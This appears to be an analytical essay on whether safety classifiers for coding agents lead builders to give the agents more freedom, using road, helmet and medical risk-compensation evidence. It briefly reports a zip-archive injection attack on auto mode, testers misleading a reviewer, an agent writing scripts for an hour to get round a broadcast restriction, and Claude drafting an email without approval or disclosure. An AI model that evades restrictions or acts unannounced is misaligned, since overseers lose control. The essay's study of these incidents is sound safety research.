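Anthropic's main evidence that people do worse is a controlled study it published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

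The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed. In this test, replacing human review with the classifier would therefore have left 116 misses, compared with 110 if testers had also reviewed everything the classifier let through.

People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is what one would expect from approval fatigue, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session and do not track changes in any one person's attention.

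The testers had no data of their own at stake, and someone protecting her own production database might read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in those sessions, so it is hard to know how much work it would have interrupted to reach the 89%.

People did much better in a browser game made by the consultancy Scale X, in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under a time limit. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses 40,000 plays containing 409,000 decisions. Players missed only 11.7% of blatantly destructive commands. They did worst on a command that runs a script with a familiar name, approving it 64.7% of the time even though the log just above it showed the script sending data to an outside server. They also blocked many safe commands, including 45% of routine deletions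 of build output. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats and players knew it was a test, so they had much more reason to be suspicious than someone at work. The time limit probably made them less accurate.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Severity 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a production database. At that level or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

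These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. If those systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage falls even if users are no safer. The model that graded the sessions may also miss the same harms as the classifier. A session counts once whether it lasts ten minutes or all night, so the figures don't measure harm per hour. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approve manually may be working on more sensitive systems.

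A test of prompt injection was even more favourable to auto mode. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate with no extra safeguards was only 0.09%, so auto mode had few successful attacks left to stop. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the attack success rate fell from 19.03% in Full Access mode to 5.83% with Auto-review. In late August 2026 Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that works 80% of the time. It hides a malicious file in a zip archive, and the file runs when ordinary-looking code loads a standard library.

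Both companies measured products they sell, and Anthropic also tested a competitor's. It notes in a footnote that OpenAI had just released a new version of Auto-review that could change the results. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and OpenAI says that Auto-review is not a "deterministic security guarantee". OpenAI's testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and a model that hid its intentions could do damage inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed.

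### The break-even rule

Whether a better check leaves a builder safer depends on how much more she does with it. Over any period,

expected harm = actions × share dangerous × miss rate × average loss

Call the product of the other three terms, without the miss rate, the exposure. If a classifier replaces a human reviewer, expected harm stays below its old level as long as exposure grows by a factor of less than

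R = old miss rate / new miss rate

The testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11.0%, so R is about 7.8. If nobody reviewed the commands before, the old miss rate is 100% and R becomes 1/m, which is the limit in the first example of Ines's classifier.

A builder can use up a factor of 7.8 sooner than they might expect. Suppose Ines doubles the agent's hours, gives it harder tasks in which twice the share of actions is dangerous, and lets it work on data whose loss would do twice the damage. None of these changes looks reckless, but together they multiply exposure by eight. Production access that made each failure ten times as damaging would exceed that factor by itself.

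If exposure grows by a factor of g and R is greater than 1, the offset is

(g − 1) / (R − 1)

With R at 7.8, doubling exposure takes back about 15% of the gain. With R at 3, it takes back half.

The table gives R for several combinations of the published results. A value below 1 means the classifier increases expected harm even if the builder changes nothing else.

| Classifier's miss rate | No review before | People miss 86%, as in the tester study | People miss 34%, as in the game |
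|---|---|---|---|
| 11%, clearly dangerous commands | 9.1 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| 17%, real actions that overstepped instructions | 5.9 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| 54%, ambiguous operations tasks, November | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 81%, ambiguous operations tasks, April | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

These test sets are not comparable, and most cells in the table combine people's results on one kind of command with a classifier's on another. People might miss far fewer than 86% on ambiguous tasks, because they know what they meant, or they might approve those commands just as quickly. Ines therefore can't find her own limit in the table, but 7.8 is near the favourable end of a very wide range.

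The flagged sessions give a rough comparison from real use. Taken at face value, the rates of 6.3% and 2.4% mean that the number of sessions could grow about 2.6-fold before as many of them contained serious unrequested harm. That figure is well below 7.8, perhaps because it already includes any extra risk that auto mode users took within a session, or because real users review more carefully than the testers did.

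The builder's habits matter as much as the classifier. Someone who approves everything unread has an R close to 1/m and can allow much more autonomy without ending up worse off. But someone who reads every prompt and misses only 10% of dangerous commands is slightly worse off with a classifier that misses 11%, even if her runs get no longer. Anthropic acknowledges this, calling auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

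Stating the scope of a task can move the limit further than changing the model behind the check. In tests by Yang and colleagues, stronger models did not consistently reduce misses. Adding a sentence that stated the scope cut Claude Code's misses from 16 of 24 to 2, which multiplies R by eight regardless of the human baseline. That sentence came from the answer key, so it was complete and correct, while one that Ines wrote might leave something out. Even so, before she buys a better classifier, she could tell the agent which tables it may change.

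## The argument that compensation is usually small, and the evidence from roads, helmets and medicine

Under the break-even rule, Ines can double her agent's exposure and still keep most of the benefit of a good classifier. The rule doesn't predict whether she will double it or multiply it by ten. Researchers have studied the same question in drivers, cyclists and patients for decades, and many think the response is small. These sceptics think most protective measures keep most of their benefit, and large responses appear only under particular conditions.

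### Seat belts

Seat belts don't protect people outside the car, so if belts make drivers careless, more of those people should die as more drivers buckle up. Cohen and Einav applied this test in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), using data from all fifty American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, when almost every state adopted a belt law.

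Some earlier studies had found that deaths outside cars rose with seat belt use. Cohen and Einav suspected that this was partly because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so they looked only at the changes in belt use that seat belt laws had produced. With that correction, belt use clearly reduced deaths among people in cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them.

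Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, far fewer than the federal government's estimate of 5,536. Careless driving could explain part of the gap. Another possible explanation is that people who buckle up because of a law drive more carefully than those who still refuse, so belts save fewer of them than one would expect.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Strict laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among car occupants. Most of their analyses show no effect on people outside cars. However, when they weighted populous states more heavily, switching from a weaker law to a strict one was associated with more deaths among people outside cars in three of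 four versions of the analysis.

Such an increase would have to be very large to cancel the benefit. In the period Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people died each year. If a law cut occupant deaths by 5%, it would save 1,750 people, so deaths outside cars would have to rise by 35% to offset it. Studies that support compensation have found much smaller increases. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reviews many of them, including an analysis of American belt laws by Evans and Graham. That analysis estimated that occupant deaths fell by about 8%, and in states with weaker laws it found 8.7% more pedestrian deaths and 14.3% more cyclist deaths.

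It is also possible to put a rough upper limit on how much of the belts' benefit to occupants was offset by careless driving. According to figures in Cohen and Einav's paper, belts prevent 40 to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents, and a strict law raises belt use by about 22 percentage points, from an average of about 30% without any law. If nobody drove differently, occupant deaths should fall by 10 to 13%. They actually fell by 5 to 9%. If careless driving explained the whole shortfall, it would have offset between a tenth and three fifths of the benefit. The true share is probably lower, since careful people may comply first and many of the laws did not cover rear seats.

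Some experiments have nevertheless found that individual drivers go faster when they wear a belt. Vrolix describes one by Streff and Geller, in which people who had first driven a go-kart without a belt went faster once they put one on. In the Netherlands, Janssen asked drivers who normally refused belts to wear them on a motorway, and they drove faster too. One of the go-kart researchers concludes in the safety magazine ISHN that risk compensation is real but does not negate the benefits of protection (*Does feeling safe make us more reckless*).

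### Brakes and cruise control

A study of taxis in Munich is harder for the sceptics to explain. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes how Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking during hard braking so that the driver can still steer. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 to test Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which predicts that better brakes will not reduce accidents in the long run.

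According to Vrolix, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, cornered more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. They also created more situations in which someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision.

Because assignment was random, reckless drivers could not have chosen the better brakes. The result doesn't prove an offset of exactly 100%, since random variation could have hidden a modest benefit. Taxi drivers also have an unusually good reason to use better brakes to drive faster, because finishing one trip sooner lets them start the next.

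Vrolix reports similar behaviour in Oslo, where taxis with anti-lock brakes followed 2.2 seconds behind the car ahead and taxis without them followed 2.8 seconds behind. In Australia, Delaney and Newstead found that cars with anti-lock brakes had fewer collisions of several kinds but ran off the road more often, with no net change in crash risk.

Crash figures for a safety device can be disappointing even if drivers don't become more reckless. On wet American roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, most likely because they could stop faster than the cars following them. Someone who looked only at the total number of crashes might have mistaken this for risk compensation.

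Adaptive cruise control is closer to Claude Code's auto mode, because it takes over work a person would otherwise do. The driver sets a speed, and the car slows by itself when it gets too close to the car ahead. *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (Monfort, Reagan and colleagues, 2022) followed 40 drivers in the Boston area who were lent a car with this feature for about four weeks. The probability of speeding was 95% with the system on and 77% under manual control.

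The study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) estimates that the extra speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%, leaving aside the system's other effects, such as longer following distances at the default settings and earlier, gentler braking. If those other effects cut fatal crashes by 20%, the extra speed would reduce the gain to 12%, offsetting 40% of the benefit. It would cancel the whole benefit only if the other effects cut fatal crashes by about 9% or less.

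Feeling safer may not be the main reason for the speeding. In the two cars tested, drivers could change the set speed in 5 mph steps with a button. IIHS thinks this may partly explain why they exceeded the limit by more. Permission settings can be just as coarse. Ines might want the agent to read one table but find it much easier to give it access to the whole database.

Drivers also pay less attention. In a test-track study that Vrolix describes, 18 drivers had to brake when the brake lights of the car ahead came on. They reacted within a safe time about a third less often when using adaptive cruise control. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* warns that a false sense of security may develop over time. A study that measured only speed would miss this loss of attention.

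### Helmets

For *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (2016), Gamble and Walker told 80 people they were in an eye-tracking study. Some wore the fake tracker on a bicycle helmet and others wore it on a baseball cap. They then played a computer game in which each button press inflated a balloon and earned imaginary money, but they lost all the money if the balloon burst. On balloons that didn't burst, helmet wearers averaged 40 presses and cap wearers 31.

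The bicycle helmet offered no protection in the balloon game, and nobody had told the participants that it was safety equipment. Gamble and Walker suggest that wearing it unconsciously brought safety to mind. If so, a scanner's green badge might make a builder bolder about risks that the scanner never examined. In this game, however, the extra risk put helmet wearers closer to the best strategy. If the balloon is equally likely to burst at any point from 1 to 128 presses, a plan to stop at n presses earns n × (1 − n/128) on average, which is highest when n is 64.

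*Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control* (Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues, 2019) used the same cover story with 40 people and a different gambling game, and did not find riskier behaviour overall. Helmet wearers chose the riskier gamble about half the time, however risky the alternative was. Both gambles had the same average payout, so this did not reduce their expected winnings.

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three were mixed, and two, both from Walker's laboratory, supported it. One of those two was the balloon experiment. In the other, Walker cycled with and without a helmet and found that motorists passed closer when he wore one, so the study measured motorists' behaviour, not the helmet wearer's. Olivier and Walter reanalysed his data in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing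 Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* and found that the helmet had no effect on whether cars passed within a metre. Olivier is also an author of the 2019 review, so this dispute involves fewer researchers than the number of papers suggests.

The count of 18 to 2 makes the sceptics' case look stronger than it is. Most of the studies compare people who wear helmets with people who don't, and in ten of them the helmet wearers behaved more safely. We would expect this result if cautious people are more likely to wear helmets. *Unhelmeted Riding, Drunk Riding, and Unlicensed Riding among Motorcyclists* (2023) also found that riders without helmets in Taiwan were more likely to be drunk or unlicensed. These comparisons don't show whether putting on a helmet changes how a particular rider behaves.

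Only three of the 23 studies measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet. Esmaeilikia and colleagues count all three as evidence against compensation, but in one of them people who normally wore helmets rode more slowly without them. The reviewers exclude this result because it shows only that taking a helmet off makes people more careful, while the theory predicts that putting one on makes them less careful. That seems too strict. If Ines shortened her agent's runs whenever the classifier was out of service, we could reasonably conclude that she allowed the longer runs because of the classifier.

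Better evidence comes from people who were new to helmets. Sundfør, Fyhri and colleagues had cyclists ride a test route with and without a helmet, then gave them all helmets to use on another route for up to two hours and tested them again. Getting used to the helmet did not make them faster, beyond the effect of practice on the test route. Two hours may be too short for a habit to form, but a large immediate response should have appeared.

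*Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a 2023 review of earlier meta-analyses, concludes that the reduction in deaths and serious injuries from wearing helmets probably outweighs any change in how people ride. For face masks, *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) reports that people stood closer to someone wearing a mask but describes the compensation as "at best partial".

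### Preventive drugs and clean test results

Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is medication that people without HIV take to avoid infection. A common worry is that people on PrEP will stop using condoms. *Give PrEP a chance* (2019) argues against framing the issue as risk compensation, and against confusing risk compensation with disinhibition, which is a loss of self-restraint, for example from being drunk. Someone who takes medication to prevent an infection still cares about the risk.

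Giving up condoms because of PrEP would be substitution. Someone who did this could still be better protected against HIV than before, particularly if they had used condoms only occasionally. But PrEP does not prevent syphilis or gonorrhoea, and condoms reduce the risk of both. Similarly, if Ines stops reviewing her agent's code because a scanner looks for exposed keys, she may be better protected against exposed keys but more likely to miss every other kind of mistake.

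A negative screening result is the closest medical parallel to a clean scan. Some people may treat it as a certificate of health and neglect their health, perhaps by ignoring a new symptom or seeing less reason to stop smoking. The damage this certificate-of-health effect could do depends on what they neglect. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people for a cancer that ten of them have. The test finds eight cases and raises no false alarms, so 992 people get a clean result. Only two of them have the cancer, which false reassurance could leave untreated. But all 992 could become careless about their blood pressure, which the test doesn't measure.

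A more accurate test would miss fewer cancers but would do nothing about neglected blood pressure. It might even make that problem worse, because people would trust the clinic more. Likewise, if a scanner almost never misses malware, Ines might worry less about whether her agent will misunderstand an instruction.

People can also be reassured when they receive no result. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* (2020) considers search engines that look for signs of illness in users' queries. Users who know about the service may assume it will alert them if they need a doctor, and so not see one even when they think they should. Only about 16% of users had searched for medical symptoms before they were diagnosed, so for most people, getting no alert would be very weak evidence that they were well. The paper raises this false reassurance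 as a possibility but doesn't measure how often it happens.

### Hedlund's four conditions

In a lecture published in 2000, the injury prevention specialist James Hedlund examined when people "use up" added safety by taking more risks. In Vrolix's summary, people are unlikely to compensate if they don't notice the safety measure, or if it neither affects them physically nor changes how safe they feel. They also need a motive to change their behaviour and enough freedom to do it.

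Anti-lock brakes in a taxi satisfy all four conditions. The driver feels the brakes working, the car is easier to control, driving faster brings in more fares, and usually nobody is watching. A seat belt gives no such feedback until there is a crash. Vrolix cites several analyses concluding that people compensate more for devices that prevent accidents than for those that only reduce injuries.

Some evidence fits the conditions less well. Airbags are invisible until they inflate, but Vrolix describes a study in which injury claims rose relative to other cars for 16 of 21 models after airbags became standard. Later data gave mixed results. Gamble and Walker also say their experiment challenges the condition that people must notice a safety measure, since their participants apparently responded to a helmet without thinking of it as a safety measure.

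The table applies the conditions to four kinds of automated check. Its entries are inferences from research on other kinds of protection, since none of these studies involved AI developers.

| Check | Is it noticed? | Whom does it affect, and how? | Motive to change | Freedom to change | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent background linter | Rarely, unless it flags something | Barely affects the builder | Unchanged | Usually high | Smallest |
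| Scanner with a green badge | Clearly, when the result appears | Makes the builder feel safer | Strong if fear was holding her back | High unless someone else controls access | Moderate and sudden |
| Classifier that removes interruptions | Throughout the work | Saves the builder effort and may make her feel safer | Strong, since longer runs get more done | Very high | Largest |
| Dashboard shown to managers | By managers, perhaps not by builders | Makes managers feel safer | Pressure to get more from agents | High for managers, who set policy | Slow but widespread |

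A classifier that removes interruptions should produce the most compensation. Like adaptive cruise control, it makes the riskier behaviour easier as well as safer, and Ines can give her agent more freedom in practice by leaving it running while she goes to lunch. The badge reassures her only once, so if she responds to it, she is more likely to make one large grant of capabilities soon afterwards. A linter she has forgotten about should have almost no effect. If she remembers it and takes the absence of warnings as approval, it could affect her much as the badge does.

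A dashboard reassures someone other than the person who knows the agent. A manager who sees forty agents marked green might let every team use production credentials, including a builder who has never looked at the dashboard and feels no safer. That decision would take longer than changing one agent's settings, but it could affect all forty agents at once.

A larger change in behaviour doesn't always produce a larger offset. By the earlier formula, (g − 1)/(R − 1), a classifier that cuts expected harm by 80% (R = 5) has an offset of 50% if Ines triples her agent's exposure (g = 3). A scanner that cuts expected harm by 20% (R = 1.25) has an offset of 200% if she increases exposure by half (g = 1.5). A weak scanner with a persuasive badge could therefore leave expected harm higher than a classifier that changes her behaviour much more.

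### What does not carry over

Drivers who take a corner too fast may hurt others, as Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* points out, but they are likely to be among the injured, which gives them a reason to slow down. Builders of AI agents often pass much of the loss on to users, such as the hotel's guests, so they have less reason than drivers to limit the extra risk they take when safety checks are added. The small offsets found on the roads may therefore understate how much these builders compensate.

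Drivers also have less room to respond than builders do. Traffic, road layout and speed limits restrict how fast they can go, and in the IIHS study the drivers who sped in 55 mph zones went only a little over 1 mph faster with cruise control than without it. A single change to an agent's settings could multiply exposure many times, even if builders were no more inclined to compensate than drivers.

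A classifier's protection may also be less stable than a seat belt's. A seat belt works just as well on an unfamiliar road, but a developer who gives an agent harder tasks because the classifier's miss rate is low may increase that miss rate as well as the exposure.

Finally, belt laws applied to people who had not asked for them, which made it easier to separate the belt's effect from the driver's character. Builders usually choose their checks, some because they are cautious, like many helmet wearers, and others because they have already decided to give an agent more access. Simply comparing builders with and without a scanner could therefore make compensation look smaller or larger than it is.

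## Whether builders give agents more freedom after adopting a check

If either of the first two views is right, builders will loosen control after adopting a check, though the views differ on whether this defeats the check's purpose. If the third is right, builders will loosen control only a little. Usage figures from Anthropic and OpenAI show that agents run with far less supervision once a classifier approves their actions. But people were already supervising agents less closely before either company released its classifier, so it is hard to tell how much of the change is a response to feeling protected.

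### Longer runs under auto mode and Auto-review

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the old default of asking for approval. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at business customers ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The change is larger for Codex, which stops for approval roughly 200 times less often than before.

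Much of this would happen even if users' attitude to risk stayed the same, because an agent that no longer asks for approval runs longer between questions. In the break-even formula, exposure grows only if the agent does more, or does more dangerous things. Treating the ninefold figure as growth in exposure would count the loss of human review twice, since the formula already accounts for it by replacing the person's miss rate with the classifier's. With R at 7.8, this mistake gives an offset of about 118%, as if auto mode had made things worse.

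The 25% figure is a better guide to how much more the agent does. If the number of actions also rose by 25% and nothing else changed, the extra exposure would offset about 4% of the gain at R = 7.8. It would offset about 42% at R = 1.6, the value for ambiguous tasks on which the classifier misses about half of the unauthorised actions. Anthropic doesn't report whether the extra pull requests came from harder tasks or involved more sensitive systems.

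Anthropic published both figures on 7 August 2026, a week before auto mode became the default, so most of the auto mode users they cover had chosen it or worked for companies that had. It is also unclear whether the 25% is relative to adopters' own earlier output or to the output of people who kept the prompts.

OpenAI describes more directly how its check, Auto-review, affects its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues write that it "increases our confidence in running long agentic tasks" without a person supervising in real time. By late April 2026, Auto-review accounted for most of the company's internal use of the Codex desktop app. This greater freedom is what risk compensation would look like, although OpenAI regards it as the feature's purpose. Trębacz and colleagues also cite the growing internal use as a reason for confidence in a wider release, but that is weak evidence of safety because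 a check can become popular without catching much.

### Three companies that adopted auto mode

Vorwerck describes how engineers at three companies use auto mode. Anthropic presumably chose these engineers because they were happy with it, so their accounts can show how builders come to give agents more freedom, but not how often this happens.

At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, the engineer Kai Zhou runs three or four sessions at once. He started one agent at 10 p.m., and by 5 a.m. it had produced three pull requests. Zhou says that only auto mode makes this possible. Nuro's engineers disliked approving prompts, but for security and legal reasons the company considered it too dangerous to skip them until it had auto mode's check.

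But Zhou had wanted this freedom before auto mode existed. He had already started building his own version, which sent each pending action to a small model, approved about 90% automatically and referred the rest to a person. He resembles a builder who plans for months to give an agent more freedom and installs the check to prepare for it.

Two engineers at Gusto, a business technology company, adopted auto mode for different reasons. Martin Emde wanted fewer prompts, and says that seeing auto mode block at the right moments gives his team "the confidence to move quickly". Chad Kunsman works in bursts of about twenty minutes and did not want longer runs. He wanted the speed of bypass mode, which skips all prompts, with less danger from a bad instruction or a prompt injection. Auto mode gave his agent less freedom than bypass mode would have.

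Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees in February 2026 and has connected it to its main customer and data systems. Its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, says that staff no longer have to monitor their agents for hours, and that the company's standard process for building software depends on auto mode. Vorwerck doesn't say when Garner Health made the connections. If it made them before adopting auto mode, the check gave the agents more freedom in practice but didn't expand their formal permissions.

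All three companies have engineers who limit auto mode where a mistake would be expensive or embarrassing. Kunsman turns it off when he works on production infrastructure and checks each action himself. Zhou turns it off when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, so he can read each review before it goes out. Magnussen has configured it not to approve messages to other people. In the formula's terms, these engineers let the number of actions grow while trying to keep the average loss down. If Ines did the same, she would let the agent fix bugs overnight in a copy of the booking system but approve every command on the live one herself.

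### Freedom that rose without a new check

Before auto mode existed, people who wanted fewer interruptions could tell Claude Code to approve everything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, while those with 750 did it in more than 40% of sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

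Anthropic interprets the two increases together as people changing how they supervise, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it doesn't fit well with the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And a user who approves every action in advance has more reason to interrupt, because the agent no longer pauses for approval.

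The rise in auto-approval may partly reflect differences between users rather than changes in individual users' behavior. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have used auto-approval more from the start. Anthropic adds that manual approval was the default, so some users may only have been changing the setting to suit their preferences.

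The longest turns also got longer between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic would have expected jumps if better models alone had caused it. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, reports a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. Users in that study interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and corrected it after a turn even more often.

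Better models probably explain some of the trend toward giving agents more freedom, since people have less reason to step in when an agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Many users also gave Claude Code wide permissions by hand. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets it run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% who allow every command that starts a language interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of these people may also have used auto mode, which had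 been available since the spring, but neither a broad rule nor bypass mode depends on a new check.

Switching to auto mode gives these users' agents less freedom. It suspends the users' broadest permission rules and relies on a classifier designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. If Ines moves from careful manual approval to auto mode, her agent gains freedom, but a colleague's agent loses some when he moves from bypass mode. An average of the two could show almost no change.

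An agent can also gain freedom without its user deciding to give it any. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. One of them, Claude, created an email draft without asking even though "Needs approval" was selected, because an automatic reviewer had approved the action. Claude didn't tell the user this. Someone who doesn't know about a check can't feel protected by it, so this extra freedom isn't risk compensation.

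### Whether builders hold back at all

A builder can respond to a new check by giving agents more freedom only if caution is limiting their freedom now. This was the main objection to Trammell's model. Two interview studies from 2026 suggest that how much caution limits builders varies a great deal between teams.

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for users. Many had made their agents less capable to make them safer. Fifteen had replaced some of the agent's choices with fixed steps or responses, eight had restricted its tools, and seven required a person to confirm or revise its actions. Twelve described a trade-off between safety measures and performance. One of them said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent becomes. A check that made some of these limits seem unnecessary could therefore lead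 such teams to remove them.

Some of the developers also gave a risk lower priority when they trusted the protection they already had. Fourteen considered how robust they thought their system was, and thirteen considered its existing data protections. This could lead to substitution, in which a team skips a safeguard it would otherwise have built. However, seventeen developers worried that controls were inconsistent, often because the controls relied on language models. Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had worked on agent risks, so other developers may be less cautious.

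Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, found less restraint among 20 people who build software engineering agents at 12 organisations. Some teams knew the risks but were reluctant to add safeguards that might reduce performance, so they had little restraint to lose by adopting a new check. One participant said that "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed" and deal with problems as they occur. Another described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it got round a restriction on broadcasting messages.

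No participant quoted in either study says a safeguard led their team to give an agent wider access. Neither study set out to investigate this, so the lack of such reports is only weak evidence against risk compensation.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, from interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of a larger group. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 55.1% said they were more likely to grant a permission when safeguards constrained risky actions, and 82.2% said they were more likely to do so in a controlled or isolated environment. Three of the interviewees said they paid less attention to requests in a controlled environment.

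This survey result is the closest any of these studies comes to builders saying that protection makes them give agents more freedom. It doesn't show how much more, because respondents only selected factors from a list. A real sandbox also limits the damage an agent can do, so it is sensible to give an agent more freedom inside one. But 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it administrator rights.

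The survey by Wu and colleagues also casts doubt on whether people adjust their care to the danger they see. Of 201 developers, 147 knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, but they did not approve actions more carefully than the rest, even after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems where failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approvals without close review for six of seven types of action.

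If bad news doesn't make people read prompts more carefully, a clean scan may not make them much less careful. But Ines's view of the danger could matter much more when she decides whether to hand over production credentials than when she clicks through her fortieth prompt of the day, because she might make that decision once a year and think about it for a week.

### Four explanations

Builders who use a check could be giving their agents more freedom for at least four reasons.

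| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | After adopting a check, builders grant access that the check doesn't itself change, such as new credentials | Dated records of grants, with builders' own estimates of the risk |
| Less friction | Runs get longer because nobody has to click, and would do so even if the prompts disappeared without a check | Run lengths and grants for the same people under prompts, auto mode and bypass mode |
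| Better models | Freedom also rises among builders who have adopted no new check | Behaviour before and after a model release, with and without a check |
| Self-selection | Adopters already gave agents more freedom, or were about to | Adopters' behaviour in the months before they adopted |

All four could apply to one person. Zhou disliked clicking on prompts and wanted unattended runs before auto mode existed, but his company considered skipping the prompts too dangerous. He also presumably had a better model by August than when Nuro adopted Claude Code in late 2025.

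The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly report averages for a mode or a group of users. They have not followed the same builders before and after adoption, or reported which credentials, tools or network access those builders added. Neither company reports what people believed about the protection.

### A natural experiment in August 2026

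Anthropic's change of default created a useful comparison. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set a different mode, so most people on those plans moved to auto mode on a date they had not chosen. Enterprise accounts had to opt in for the time being.

Researchers with access to Anthropic's usage records could compare how each group changed. Team and Enterprise accounts would be the best groups to compare, since both belong to organisations. Suppose the average Team account had 4.0 connected tools in July and 5.0 in September, while the average Enterprise account went from 6.0 to 6.6. The estimated effect of the new default would be 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 tools per account. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a better model released to both in August.

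The most informative outcomes would be those that auto mode doesn't directly change, including new credentials, connected tools, access to production and total hours of use. Time between interruptions would be nearly useless because auto mode increases it automatically. The analysis should include everyone whose default changed, even those who switched back, because excluding them would reintroduce self-selection. It should also separate people who had used manual approval from those who had bypassed it, because the change gives the first group's agents more freedom and the second group's less.

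The comparison has several weaknesses. Team and Enterprise accounts may already have been on different paths, which researchers could check using records from June and July. A week before the switch, Anthropic also stopped charging users on the affected plans for the classifier's overhead, so they may have used the agent more because it was cheaper. And Anthropic planned to extend the default to Enterprise within about a month, which is long enough to detect immediate changes to permissions but perhaps not slow changes in company policy. The rollout to most other Claude apps in late October allows a second comparison, since Enterprise accounts will again follow later.

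Even a clear finding that builders give agents more freedom after adopting a check would not fully show whether they do so because they feel safer or because the check makes agents easier to run. For example, more tools become useful when an agent can run all night, so a builder might connect them without feeling any safer.

### An experiment with scan results

A randomised experiment could isolate the effect of feeling protected. Researchers would give every participant the same agent, add-on and software to maintain, and pay them more for fixing bugs and less for any damage. One group would see no scan, a second would be told that a scanner had found no problems, and a third would get the same result and be told plainly what the scanner can't detect. The researchers would record whether participants grant the agent production credentials and network access, how long they let it run, and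 which actions they insist on approving.

An experiment would give all builders the same model and prompts, and randomly choose who sees a scan. If builders who see a clean scan give their agents more freedom than those who see no scan, then better models, reduced friction and self-selection can't be the reason.

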